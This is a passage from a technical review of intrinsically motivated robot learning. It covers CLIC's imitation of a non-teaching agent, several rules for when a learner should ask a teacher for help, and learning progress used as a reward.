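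The Yumi robot asked for task breakdowns, practised them, and then mostly worked alone, whereas the ant came to rely on the language model for most of its decisions. The language model did not learn during training. Testing the Commander alone at the end of a run would show whether it had learned anything from the language model, or whether the ant could find the exit only with the model's help.

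## Imitating someone who is not teaching: CLIC

The teachers in the SGIM experiments and the language model in the maze were there to help the learner. Most of the skilled behaviour a household robot could watch isn't meant to teach it. Someone might take a key from a drawer and open a cupboard to get a plate, without pointing out which step mattered. The tennis player has a similar problem if she watches a stranger practising on the next court, because he won't tell her which of his shots are worth copying.

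CLIC (Fournier, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) is a program that learns in a simulated world with several objects and no rewards. Its name stands for Curriculum Learning and Imitation for Control, where a curriculum is the order in which a learner takes up different skills. A second agent, called Bob, pursues his own goals in the same world. CLIC can watch Bob but does not know what he is trying to do. He may be working on an object that CLIC has already mastered, or on one that only he can operate.

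*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, together called the expert. The learner tries to match the expert's behaviour as closely as it can. According to Fournier and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers often also assume that the expert means to guide the learner and demonstrates a single task, which the learner does not have to identify. Fournier and colleagues dropped both assumptions. CLIC tries to gain control of the objects, and it copies Bob only as a means to that.

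Borsa, Munos and Piot (2017) had already shown, in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, that a learner can benefit from another agent even when it sees only the effects of that agent's actions. But their learner's reward was tied to what the other agent did, which gave it a reason to pay attention. CLIC has no such reward, so it has to generate its own motivation to attend to the other agent.

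### Goals about single objects

The basic test world is an 11 by 11 grid with six objects. CLIC starts each episode in the centre and can move up, down, left or right, or touch. Every object has to be switched from its initial state to another, written as 1. To do this, CLIC must touch a particular list of squares in the right order, without knowing the list beforehand. The lists represent the several steps that handling a real object can take, so objects with longer lists are harder. A quarter of the time, the previous action is repeated instead of the one CLIC chose.

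CLIC perceives eight numbers, two for its own position and one for the state of each object. At the start of an episode it picks one object, $f$, and a value $g$ to set it to, which was always 1 in these experiments. It then rewards itself at every step by the rule

$$R_f(s, g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if object } f \text{ has the value } g \text{ in state } s,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

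The episode ends when the object reaches that value or after 200 steps. The agent loses a point for each step short of the goal, so it scores highest by taking the quickest route.

A neural network estimates how much reward CLIC can expect from each action in each state. It gives a separate set of estimates for every object, 30 in all, because a step to the left may be right for opening the box and wrong for finishing the jigsaw. Let $Q^f(s,a)$ be the estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal concerns object $f$. After each step, CLIC moves this estimate towards

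$$R_f(s', g) + \gamma\, \tilde Q^f\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q^f(s', a')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the state it has just reached, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\tilde Q$ is an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. This is a standard method called double DQN.

CURIOUS, the robot-arm learner that also followed absolute learning progress, had one set of outputs and received the chosen activity as an input. Fournier and colleagues tried this design and found that the network generalized too much from one object to the next, predicting high rewards for objects that the agent could not yet control.

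The researchers gave CLIC the list of objects, so it did not have to discover that its world contains separate objects. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of learners that set their own goals, accordingly places CLIC among those for which an engineer has defined the possible goals and rewards in advance.

### Demonstrations of whatever Bob changed

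Every 5,000 steps, Bob gives 25 performances, and CLIC records his states and actions. CLIC cannot observe Bob's goals, so it uses changes in the objects to decide what he demonstrated. If an object reached the value 1, CLIC treats everything Bob did up to then as a demonstration of how to set that object to 1. The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, a technique in which a learner that misses its goal trains as if the state it reached had been the goal.

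One performance can therefore yield several demonstrations. Suppose Bob picks up a missing piece and then completes a jigsaw puzzle. The first part becomes a demonstration of picking up the piece, and the whole performance becomes a demonstration of completing the puzzle. CLIC can use its own reward formula to calculate what each of Bob's steps would have earned for either object.

CLIC then carries out 100 steps of imitation. In each one it chooses an object, takes a batch of Bob's moves that it has relabelled for that object, and corrects its estimates in the ordinary way. At the same time it pushes up the estimate for the action Bob took, by reducing

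$$J = \max_a \big[\, Q^f(s_B, a) + l(a_B, a) \,\big] - Q^f(s_B, a_B),$$

where $s_B$ is the state Bob was in, $a_B$ is what he did there, and $l$ is 0 for Bob's own action and 1 for any other. Suppose Bob touched a square, and the network values touching at −5 and moving left at −4.5. Then $J$ is −3.5 + 5 = 1.5. It falls to zero only when touching is at least one point better than every alternative. CLIC thus copies Bob's movements, but in the service of results that it has picked out for itself.

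### One progress estimate for practice and imitation

CLIC chooses which object to practise on in its next episode and which object to imitate Bob on in each of the 100 imitation steps. It makes both choices with the same probabilities, which depend on competence progress.

As in CURIOUS, competence is a recent success rate. At step $k$, $C_k(f)$ covers CLIC's last 100 attempts at object $f$, and progress compares it with the rate over the 100 attempts before those, $C_{k-l}(f)$:

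$$LP_k(f) = \max\big(\,\lvert C_k(f) - C_{k-l}(f) + \lambda\rvert - \lambda,\ 0\,\big).$$

CLIC measures progress only from its own attempts, so watching Bob open a lock adds nothing to its progress on the lock until CLIC starts opening it more often itself.

CLIC then chooses an object by the same rule as CURIOUS. It chooses at random 20% of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.2$) and with probability proportional to progress the other 80%. Suppose CLIC has the following record on six objects, with invented success rates.

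| Object | Success in earlier 100 attempts | Success in latest 100 | Progress | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 40% | 70% | 0.3 | 63% |
| Jigsaw | 0% | 10% | 0.1 | 23% |
| Lamp (mastered) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 3% |
| Three others (never yet set) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 3% each |

The box's share is 0.2 ÷ 6 + 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.63. If Bob's latest performances changed all six objects, CLIC would spend about 63 of its 100 imitation steps on the box and 23 on the jigsaw, and it would divide its own practice in the same proportions. It would still try each of the other four objects about once in 30 episodes. A gain of 0.1 over 100 attempts may be partly luck, so the jigsaw's share is less certain than it appears.

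The constant $\lambda$ in the progress formula is meant to control how much forgetting counts. Fournier and colleagues wanted CLIC to return to an object it was losing control of, but only after a large enough drop in success rate, so that it would prioritize new objects over keeping old ones perfect. A drop counts only if it is larger than $2\lambda$. They report setting $\lambda$ to 0.5, which means no drop can count, because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1. For example, a fall from 80% to 50% gives |−0.3 + 0.5| − 0.5 = −0.3, which the formula turns into 0, and even a fall from 100% to 0% gives 0. Gains are unaffected. If they used the printed value, forgetting never led CLIC to practice an object, and CLIC had to rediscover a lost skill through its random choices. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, the fall from 80% to 50% would have counted as progress of 0.2.

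### Learning from what Bob happens to do

Fournier and colleagues ran each condition 10 times and compared the median runs. In the basic world, Bob did nothing, worked on three of the six objects, or worked on all six, depending on the condition. CLIC learned faster the more objects Bob used. When he used three, CLIC mastered those first, reaching an average competence of about 0.5 over all six, and then learned the others on its own.

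They also built a world in which the objects depend on each other. Setting object 2 requires setting object 1 and then touching some further squares, object 3 requires object 2, and so on up to object 6. Exploration alone rarely reaches the later objects, so this world is much harder to learn without help. Bob either did nothing, worked on object 4, or worked on objects 5 and 6. CLIC learned to set the objects he was aiming for and the ones he had to set on the way, which is what the relabelling should achieve.

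When Bob only ever worked on object 4, CLIC gained control of objects 1 to 4, but the harder objects were too difficult for it, even though object 5 needs only one more list of squares. Watching Bob helped CLIC roughly up to the object he worked on, and its own exploration did not take it much further.

### Following a taught order

In another experiment in the basic world, Bob acted as a teacher. He showed CLIC how to set object 1 until its competence on that object passed 0.9, then moved on to object 2, and so on. If its competence on an earlier object fell below 0.9, he demonstrated that object again. He taught CLIC-RND, a version that chose every object at random ($\varepsilon = 1$), in the same way.

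CLIC learned the objects almost one at a time, in Bob's order. CLIC-RND began in that order but learned objects 4, 5 and 6 before Bob had shown them, because it was practising them by itself. CLIC follows Bob's order because its progress signal reinforces the learning that his demonstrations start. A few demonstrations of object 2 raise CLIC's success on it, which makes CLIC most likely to choose that object when it practises or imitates. This extra practice and imitation raises its success further. Once the success rate levels off, CLIC moves on to Bob's next object.

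CLIC did not gain control of the whole grid any sooner by following Bob's sequence. Fournier and colleagues explain that the six objects have nothing in common, so skill with one does not help with the next, and that the network overfits when it trains on one object at a time. The experiment therefore shows that Bob can steer CLIC, but not that steering helps. In the abstract of the revised journal version of *CLIC*, Fournier, Colas and colleagues (2021) describe this result more modestly, saying that CLIC can still follow Bob even though it chooses what to imitate.

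Bob also needed to know CLIC's success rate on each object at all times. A human teacher would not have this information and would have to keep testing the learner to find out when to move on.

### Ignoring what only Bob can do

Fournier and colleagues then made some objects impossible for CLIC to control. Bob could still operate all six, but when CLIC touched the right squares for certain objects, nothing happened. CLIC could control three of the objects in one world and only one in another, and it was not told which.

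CLIC learned faster than CLIC-RND in both worlds, and by a wider margin in the world with a single controllable object. CLIC-RND gained little from having fewer objects to master because it kept dividing its effort among all six. Its results also varied more from run to run, because they depended on how early it found the controllable objects.

In the runs with one controllable object, CLIC's progress on that object jumped at around 50,000 steps. CLIC then imitated Bob more on that object and practised more with it on its own, while imitating him less on the others. CLIC-RND had a similar burst of progress but did not use it, and spent as many steps imitating Bob on an object it could never control as on the one it could. Under the sampling rule, a random learner spends a sixth of its effort on the only useful object, while a learner that follows progress can spend up to 83% on it.

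When CLIC could control all six objects, choosing by progress worked no better than the random choice in CLIC-RND. The objects were equally hard and unrelated, so no order of practice was better than another, and random choice wasted no effort on anything impossible. This agrees with the results for CURIOUS, where following progress helped more as the researchers added impossible activities.

### Ignoring what is already mastered

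In the world where each object depends on the one before, Bob sets object 1 in every performance but object 6 in only one in six if he chooses his target objects at random. A learner that copies whatever it sees will therefore get far more examples of the easy objects. The imbalance is worse if Bob teaches in order, because he starts with the easy objects and repeats them.

CLIC learned faster than CLIC-RND in this world. The difference was larger when Bob taught in order, but it was also clear when he chose at random, at least early in the run.

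In one case that Fournier and colleagues followed in detail, CLIC-RND at 400,000 steps had mastered objects 1 and 2 but not object 3. Bob was therefore demonstrating object 3, which required him to set the other two as well. CLIC-RND chose at random which of the three objects to imitate him on, so about two-thirds of its imitation was of things it could already do. CLIC had stopped imitating Bob on object 1 as soon as its success rate on that object reached 100%.

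These experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from choosing what to imitate. CLIC used learning progress to choose both what to practice and what to imitate, while CLIC-RND chose both at random. Fournier and colleagues did not test a learner that used progress for only one of the two choices.

### How far Bob resembles a real stranger

Bob is easier to learn from than a stranger would be. He is an expert whose only errors occur because the environment sometimes repeats actions. He has the same five actions as CLIC, and CLIC perceives his position in the same form as its own, so the correspondence problem arises only with objects that Bob can operate and CLIC cannot.

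Three of CLIC's four researchers later criticised this kind of set-up in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021). The paper discusses methods that put an expert's experience into the learner's memory as though it were the learner's own. CLIC does this with all of Bob's relabelled moves, including those for objects it chooses not to imitate. Such methods assume that learner and expert see the world from the same viewpoint, have the same actions, and get the same results from them. Sigaud and colleagues think this cannot yet happen in real life, and that natural learners are more likely to emulate. They cite a study of 30 children building with blocks under a tutor's guidance, in which no child blindly copied the tutor's movements. The children imitated only acts they could already perform fairly well.

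The assumption does not hold well for objects that only Bob can operate. The lock opens when Bob touches it, but not when CLIC touches it from the same square. Both events go into the same memory, where they contradict each other. Choosing by progress keeps CLIC from using its imitation steps on the lock, but it does not remove Bob's successes from that memory.

### Choosing what to imitate, but not whether to ask

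Bob appears every 5,000 steps, whether or not its performances are useful to CLIC, and they carry no penalty, unlike the help in SGIM-ACTS, which the robot had to request and was penalized for. By step 400,000, Bob has appeared 80 times and given 2,000 performances. Fournier and colleagues say they did not try to limit the number, because Bob is a program carrying out its own tasks, not a person with limited time.

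CLIC therefore decides what to imitate but not whether to ask for help. It can ignore most of what it sees, whereas the SGIM-D fishing robot, which also received demonstrations on a fixed schedule, worked on each one as it came.

CLIC could not easily be given the choice between watching Bob and practising, because it tracks progress only by object, whereas SGIM-ACTS has a separate progress estimate for each strategy. If CLIC gets better at the lock after watching Bob and practising for 5,000 steps, it cannot tell which of the two led to the improvement. This does no harm while neither activity carries a penalty. To judge whether watching Bob was worth a penalty, or which of two agents like Bob to watch, CLIC would need a separate estimate for each source of data.

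### Later systems

No system published up to 2026 appears to extend CLIC directly. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) presents an unrelated robot method, also called CLIC, that learns from corrective feedback.

The closest successors to CLIC, by some of the same researchers, kept the progress signal or the self-set goals but dropped Bob. DECSTR, a simulated robot that arranges blocks, chooses goals by multiplying absolute learning progress by failure rate, so it favours goals it is still bad at. In the example above, the box would score 0.3 × 0.3 and the jigsaw 0.1 × 0.9. Both equal 0.09, so they would get equal practice, whereas CLIC gives the box almost three times as much.

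Other agents from this group learn from a tutor who communicates with them. IMAGINE receives descriptions of what it has just done, such as "you grasped a red rose", and turns them into goals. GANGSTR, which stacks up to five blocks, has a simulated tutor that suggests a goal at the edge of what it can do and then another just beyond. It did better when the tutor took part in a moderate share of its episodes than in all or none of them. It pursues every suggestion immediately, and Sigaud and colleagues would like such agents to weigh a tutor's goals against their own. Their checklist of abilities for teachable agents includes learning by watching people who are not trying to teach. They mark IMAGINE, DECSTR and GANGSTR as lacking this ability, although CLIC had made a start on it two years earlier.

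Other researchers have studied uncooperative demonstrators without using learning progress. In *PsiPhi-Learning* (2021), the learner has recordings of several other agents whose goals and skill are unknown and who have no reason to teach it. Each recording is labelled with the agent that made it, which CLIC did not need because it had only one Bob. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts learners in a shared world with independent agents that pursue their own rewards. When learners picked up behaviour from the others, they went on to outperform agents trained alone, and even the experts they had watched. In both studies, the learner can judge from its environment's reward whether copying helped.

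## Learning progress compared with other reasons to ask for help

The SGIM robots ask a teacher again when asking has recently made them better. Most designers of learning machines have instead had their learners ask when they are unsure what to do, when a teacher performs better than they do, or when they expect an answer to be informative.

### A small gap between the best and worst actions

An early rule comes from Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. His learner decided for itself when to ask a trainer what to do next, and the trainer always answered. The learner based the decision on its own estimates of how much reward each action would bring. If $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, the gap is

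$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

and the learner asks when the gap is small. A beginner that has learned nothing about a state rates all its actions alike, so the gap there is close to zero.

Suppose the tennis player estimates her chance of winning the point at 52% with a lob, 50% with a drive and 49% with a drop shot. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 3 points, so she asks for help. With estimates of 80%, 50% and 10%, she plays the lob without asking.

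Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, point out that equal values can also mean the choice doesn't matter. If any stroke would win the point, the gap is zero, but the player has no reason to ask for help. The worst action can also distort the measure. If she adds "let the ball go", with a 0% chance of winning the point, to the lob, drive and drop shot, the gap rises to 52 points, though she is no surer which stroke to play.

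Torrey and Taylor used the same formula to decide when a teacher should give advice. Their teacher, a program that had already learned Pac-Man, could advise a beginner on 1,000 moves, about half the length of one well-played game. Beginners learned slightly faster when the teacher saved its advice for states with a large gap than when it gave the advice at the start. They learned faster still when the teacher also knew their intended move and corrected them only if it was wrong. A learner that decides for itself when to ask has only half-trained estimates and doesn't know which of its choices are mistakes.

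Experience is another possible measure of confidence. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, counted how often each agent had revised its estimates in a state. The teacher advised often in states where its count was higher, and less often as the student caught up. In a maze from Clouse's thesis, students taught this way learned about as fast as students whose teacher ignored the counts, with about a hundredth of the advice.

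### Low confidence in the next action

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, applied the idea to learning from a person's demonstrations. Their agent rates its confidence in the action it is about to take, and if that confidence is low, it asks for a demonstration instead of acting. They found that the agent needed fewer demonstrations this way than when the teacher chose what to show. The teacher could also correct the agent after a mistake, which helps when the agent is confidently wrong and so does not ask.

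Later systems differ mainly in how they estimate confidence. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that estimates how much its total future reward could vary. It can call an expert a limited number of times, and does so when success looks doubtful. The robot in Gokmen, Ho and Khansari's *Asking for Help* (2023) estimates the value of its current situation and asks for help when the estimate predicts failure. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the student learns a model of the teacher from earlier advice and, depending on its uncertainty, asks the teacher, consults the model or acts on its own.

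A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task and see how much they disagree. *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Nuttall, 2022) reports that researchers have done little to compare such measures with one another.

Some of these robots ask for help for a different reason than the SGIM robots do. Gokmen and colleagues wanted robots that could work without a person watching each one, so their robots ask for help to prevent imminent failures. Competence progress is of little use for that, because a robot about to drop a tray needs someone to take over whether or not it will get better at carrying trays.

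### Uncertainty that more data could remove

A learner can be unsure because it has too little data (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because the outcome itself varies (*aleatoric* uncertainty). The player's doubt about a coach's unfamiliar serve is epistemic, while her doubt about where the wind will drop a leaf is mostly aleatoric. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more data.

Kulak and Calinon (2023), in *Combining Social and Intrinsically-Motivated Learning for Multi-Task Robot Skill Acquisition*, built a rule on this distinction. Their simulated seven-joint arm had to move a can to chosen positions, some of them so far away that it had to throw. From its stored movements $W$, the robot built a statistical model of which movements bring the can to which positions. Let $EE(W)$ be the epistemic uncertainty about the right movement, averaged over all target positions. The value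 of a new example $w$ is the amount by which it would reduce that average:

$$EER(w) = EE(W) - EE(W \cup \{w\}).$$

The robot has to estimate how much a demonstration would reduce its uncertainty before it receives one. It finds the target where it is most uncertain, predicts the demonstration it would most likely receive, adds that to its memory, refits the model and measures how far the uncertainty falls. It does the same for the most informative movement it could try by itself, then chooses the option with the larger predicted fall.

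Kulak and Calinon averaged 20 runs, each of which began with two demonstrations and continued for 20 steps. For the first five steps the robot almost always asked for a demonstration. After that it asked and practised about equally often, so practice made up 36% of its choices overall. Its throws were about as accurate as those of a robot that asked at every step, though it received 36% fewer demonstrations. At steps 15 and 20, its error was about 15% lower than that of a robot that received the same number of demonstrations but did not practise.

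The researchers also tested a robot that practised at random 36% of the time. At step 5 it did worse than the robot that chose by uncertainty, but later it did about as well. Choosing by uncertainty therefore helped early on, when the right choice was nearly always to ask. The researchers did not test a fixed schedule with demonstrations first and practice afterwards, which might have done as well.

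Kulak and Calinon make two objections to choosing by learning progress, as SGIM-ACTS does. The first is that it needs a measure of competence, which they describe as an external reward. This is only partly fair, since an SGIM robot calculates its competence from its distance to a goal it set itself, though it must be able to measure that distance. The second, stronger objection is that measuring competence before and after every episode takes many extra movements, which is easy in simulation but slow on a physical robot. Their own rule takes computing time instead of extra movements, because the robot refits its model for every option it considers.

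The two signals are more similar than this dispute suggests. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) uses the term "empirical measures" for signals that estimate progress from how much recent data has improved learning. Competence progress is one of these. Expected uncertainty reduction forecasts improvement, so the robot can use it before it has ever asked for help, but the forecast is only as good as the robot's model. Forecasting was easy here because the demonstrations came from a stored set of 460 movements made for the same arm. A teacher with a different body could have supplied movements that looked informative but didn't work.

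### The teacher who performs best

A learner can also decide when to ask for help by comparing its performance with that of its possible teachers. In *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*, several agents learn side by side and announce their average performance. An agent asks the best agent for advice when its own average falls below a set fraction, usually 0.8, of the best agent's. If the best agent averages 60 points, the others ask when they average less than 48. Because each average covers all situations, an agent with a poor overall record would follow the best agent's advice even in the situation it handles best itself.

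Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, make the comparison separately in each state. Their algorithm, RPI (Robust Policy Improvement), estimates the total reward $V^k(s)$ that each teacher $k$ would collect from state $s$ onwards, and the reward $V_n(s)$ that the learner would collect after $n$ rounds of training. The standard to beat is

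$$f^+(s) = \max\{V^1(s), \dots, V^K(s), V_n(s)\}.$$

Suppose one coach would win 60% of points from the baseline, another 40%, and the player herself 50%. She then learns baseline play from the first coach. If she would win 70% of points at the net and both coaches would win fewer, she relies on her own play at the net. The algorithm also looks one step ahead and favours actions that would improve on $f^+$, so the learner can outperform all its teachers.

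The learner doesn't know these values in advance. In each round it acts until a random moment, then picks one policy to finish the episode and uses the result to update its estimate for that policy. Like an SGIM robot, it therefore has to try a teacher before judging them. On eight simulated control and manipulation tasks, RPI did better than earlier methods, and it gradually moved from imitating to learning from its own rewards.

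A high value means that a teacher is good at the task, but such a teacher may not help the learner improve. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a player would keep copying a coach whose serve is slightly better than hers, even if she had gained nothing from him in a month. Under a progress rule, she would soon turn to something else. The value rule also needs a reward for the task, which robots in developmental robotics usually lack unless they score their own performance on goals they set themselves.

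### The most informative answer

The most capable teacher may not give the most useful answers, even when the learner only wants to know what people prefer. In Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, a program learns a reward function by asking people which of two items is better. Each teacher has a rationality $\beta$. If the rewards of items $i$ and $j$ are $R(i)$ and $R(j)$, the teacher picks $i$ with probability

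$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(i)-R(j))}} .$$

A teacher with $\beta = 0$ answers at random, and one with a very high $\beta$ almost always picks the better item.

Suppose the program knows that one restaurant is better than another but not whether the difference is 1 or 2. A teacher with $\beta = 4$ picks the better one 98.2% of the time if the difference is 1 and 99.97% of the time if it is 2, so the program will almost certainly hear the same answer either way. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so the program can learn more about the size of the difference from how often this teacher makes mistakes.

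The program asks whichever teacher it expects to bring its beliefs closest to the true reward. Barnett and colleagues tested it 100 times with 21 simulated teachers, whose $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4, and 100 questions about restaurants. It learned more accurately than programs that always asked the most rational teacher, picked one at random, or always asked one with $\beta = 1$. It began with the more rational teachers to learn which features people liked, then turned to less rational ones to learn how much they liked them. But it knew every teacher's $\beta$ beforehand, and all the teachers shared the same preferences, whereas a household robot wouldn't know its teachers' $\beta$ or whether their preferences matched.

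A learner can also decide whether to ask by weighing the penalty for asking against the value of the information it could get. *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Vandenhof, 2020) treats a request as one more action, which the learner can take in any state for a fixed penalty. In a maze and in the Atari game Freeway, this learner collected more reward with the teacher than standard reinforcement learning did alone.

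If each request for help subtracts a fixed penalty from the learner's reward, a small amount of progress may not justify asking. The cost weights in SGIM-ACTS work differently, because any progress gives a teacher some interest value.

### Four shots on one court

The rules disagree most about tasks on which a learner is failing. Suppose the tennis player has four things she could work on:

- She has mastered the soft forehand.
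- She wants to knock a leaf to a chosen spot in a gale, which is pure luck.
- She has never got a topspin serve over the net, but a coach could fix her grip in one lesson.
- She admires a smash that only her two-metre coach is tall enough to reach.

The table shows how she would behave under each rule, based on the definitions rather than an experiment. It leaves out the rule for learning preferences, which does not concern skills.

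| Reason to ask | Soft forehand | Leaf in a gale | Topspin serve | Coach's smash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap between actions | Doesn't ask, unless any stroke would do | Keeps asking | Asks at once | Keeps asking |
| Low confidence in the action | Doesn't ask | Keeps asking if the coach's advice varies | Asks at once | Stops when she can predict his stroke |
| Expected fall in epistemic uncertainty | Has little reason to ask | Stops after enough examples | Asks at once | Stops after enough examples |
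| Highest estimated value | Relies on herself | Follows whoever has been lucky | Follows the coach once she has tried his advice | Ignores him if she judges his advice by her own results |
| Competence progress | Seldom asks | Seldom asks | Asks late, then often | Asks a few times, then stops |

Learning progress works worst for the serve. The player has failed every time, so practising alone shows no progress. She also has no record of lessons, so she will take one only in a random episode. Since 5% of SGIM-ACTS episodes are random, a robot with seven strategies and 20 regions of equal size would try one particular strategy in one particular region about once in 2,800 episodes. The wait is shorter early on, because the robot starts with a few large regions. A designer can shorten the wait by making more choices random, but the robot then spends more of its time on leaves and smashes. After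 the first successful lesson the signal works well, because her success rate jumps and she books another.

Under the first three rules she asks about the serve straight away. But all her attempts at the smash fail, so her estimates for the different strokes stay equally low, and under the gap rule she keeps asking the coach for as long as she keeps trying. Under the confidence rule she stops asking, but only because she has learned which stroke the coach would play, even though she still can't reach the ball. Learning progress handles this case best, as it did when SGIM-ACTS stopped copying the teacher whose movements it misread.

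A rule based on expected uncertainty avoids most of the wasted requests for help with the leaf, provided the learner's model correctly separates randomness from ignorance. If the model treats random results as a pattern it hasn't yet found, the learner keeps asking about the leaf too.

Suppose instead that she has settled into a safe, weak serve that she can repeat perfectly. She is sure of it, so the uncertainty rules give her no reason to ask. Her progress has also stopped, so under the progress rule she would ask only by chance. Only the value rule would lead her to ask, because the coach's serve wins more points than hers.

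These weaknesses suggest using uncertainty to trigger the first request for help and progress to decide whether to make another. The player would ask about the serve and the smash right away, then stop asking about the smash after a few lessons that brought no improvement. SGIM-IM has a crude version of this, a starting phase in which the robot tries every strategy before it begins choosing by progress.

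### The comparison nobody in these studies ran

None of the studies described here tests progress against uncertainty as a reason to ask for help. Kulak and Calinon criticise the progress signal but did not test it. The robots they compared with their own chose at random or always used the same strategy. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) compares more rules for when to ask than most studies do. Its students ask from the start until their budget runs out, at random, when uncertain, when a state is unfamiliar, or when the advice would be new to them, but none asks according to its progress.

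The published results don't allow an indirect comparison either, because the researchers tested each rule in a different setting, chosen to suit it. A table in Nguyen's thesis lists Kulak and Calinon's learner with one continuous task and one helpful teacher, and SGIM-ACTS with several tasks and several teachers, some of them unhelpful. RPI had several teachers and a single task.

The results for CURIOUS and CLIC suggest that a progress rule would help most in a test with many impossible tasks. The can-throwing task had no impossible targets and no bad teacher, so a robot using a progress rule would have had little to avoid but would still have had to test its competence. A fair test would include all four of the tennis player's shots and measure the number of requests as well as the final skill.

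## Learning progress as the reward for interacting with a teacher

A rule based on learning progress can help a robot decide whether to ask for help again. In her 2024 thesis, Nguyen goes further and proposes treating a learner's interactions with teachers as a reinforcement learning problem, in which the learner acts on people as well as objects and its reward is the progress that follows.

Nguyen starts from the *reward hypothesis* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Under this hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, over time. She points out that researchers have tested the hypothesis only on agents that learn alone, and asks which reward should guide an agent that can also turn to teachers, some of them unreliable.

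Researchers who study emotion in computing would look for the answer in feelings, with a teacher's smile or frown acting as a reward from outside. Nguyen instead treats other people as sources of information. The learner finds out by sampling what each of them can offer, and its reason for asking is its own improvement. She writes the motivation to use strategy $\sigma$ on goal $\omega$ as

$$im(\sigma, \omega) = \kappa(\sigma) \times \text{progress}(\sigma, \omega),$$

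where the progress is the average over recent episodes and $\kappa$ is the cost weight. Because practising alone counts as a strategy too, one formula covers practice, mimicry, emulation and requests for a task breakdown. A designer doesn't have to invent a separate reward for asking, and the surroundings don't have to supply a score.

Nguyen bases the proposal on the SGIM robots and CLIC. These learners used progress to choose among options, but none learned to maximise total progress, which is what the reward hypothesis is about.

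### One choice at a time

SGIM-ACTS picks a region and strategy based only on recent progress. Nguyen presents this as a multi-armed bandit, in which the learner doesn't plan ahead, whereas a reinforcement learner takes account of reward that arrives much later.

To make progress a reward in the full sense, a designer would have to describe the learner's social situation to it, including which teachers are present, what they have already explained and how busy they are. The learner would then train a policy over whole sequences of exchanges. Such a policy could learn to accept early exchanges that bring no immediate progress. If the tennis player asks her coach what he means by "open the racket face", her shots don't improve that day, so a one-step rule gives the question no credit. A policy trained over many lessons could learn to ask the question early because the answer makes the next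 ten lessons more useful.

A robot could also learn to ration its questions. Lopes and Montesano distinguish costs that depend only on the current action, such as the energy used to take a measurement, from costs that depend on earlier actions, such as the distance from the robot's last stop to the next. A teacher's patience also depends on earlier actions, because each question adds to those already asked. A policy that took the teacher's recent workload into account, instead of using a fixed cost weight, could save its questions for when they matter.

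Such a policy would be hard to train because it would need so much experience. Each training episode would last a robot's whole period of learning, because only the total learning progress over that period shows how well the robot dealt with its teachers. The physical Yumi robot needed a month for one such period, so a hundred episodes would take more than eight years.

### Multiplying, dividing or subtracting the cost

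The 2024 formula multiplies progress by $\kappa$, whereas SGIM-ACTS divides by it, although $\kappa$ is described as a cost in both. Suppose a lesson has recently brought the tennis player progress of 0.3 at a cost of 2, and practising alone has brought 0.2 at a cost of 1. If she divides, the lesson is worth 0.15 and practice 0.20, so she practises. If she multiplies, the lesson is worth 0.60 and practice still 0.20, so she books the lesson, partly because of its higher cost.

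Multiplying by $\kappa$ makes sense if it measures how willing a teacher is to help, since a more willing teacher should get a higher number. Nguyen says the weight represents teachers' availability and willingness, but calls it a cost in the same sentence. Nguyen and Oudeyer give the SGIM-ACTS weight the same double meaning. The two formulas agree if the 2024 weight is one divided by the cost, so that a lesson with a cost of 2 gets a weight of 0.5. Putting the old costs into the new formula would make the robot favor the teachers it was meant to ask less often.

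A third possibility is to subtract a penalty, as Vandenhof's learner does with a fixed amount for each request. The designer then has to decide how much progress one unit of penalty is worth. The table compares the rules when both options help and when both do harm.

| Rule | Both help (lesson +0.3, practice +0.2) | Choice | Both harm (lesson −0.3, practice −0.2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by cost | 0.15 against 0.20 | Practice | −0.15 against −0.20 | Lesson |
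| Multiply by cost | 0.60 against 0.20 | Lesson | −0.60 against −0.20 | Practice |
| Subtract 0.05 per unit of cost | 0.20 against 0.15 | Lesson | −0.40 against −0.25 | Practice |
| Subtract 0.15 per unit of cost | 0.00 against 0.05 | Practice | −0.60 against −0.35 | Practice |

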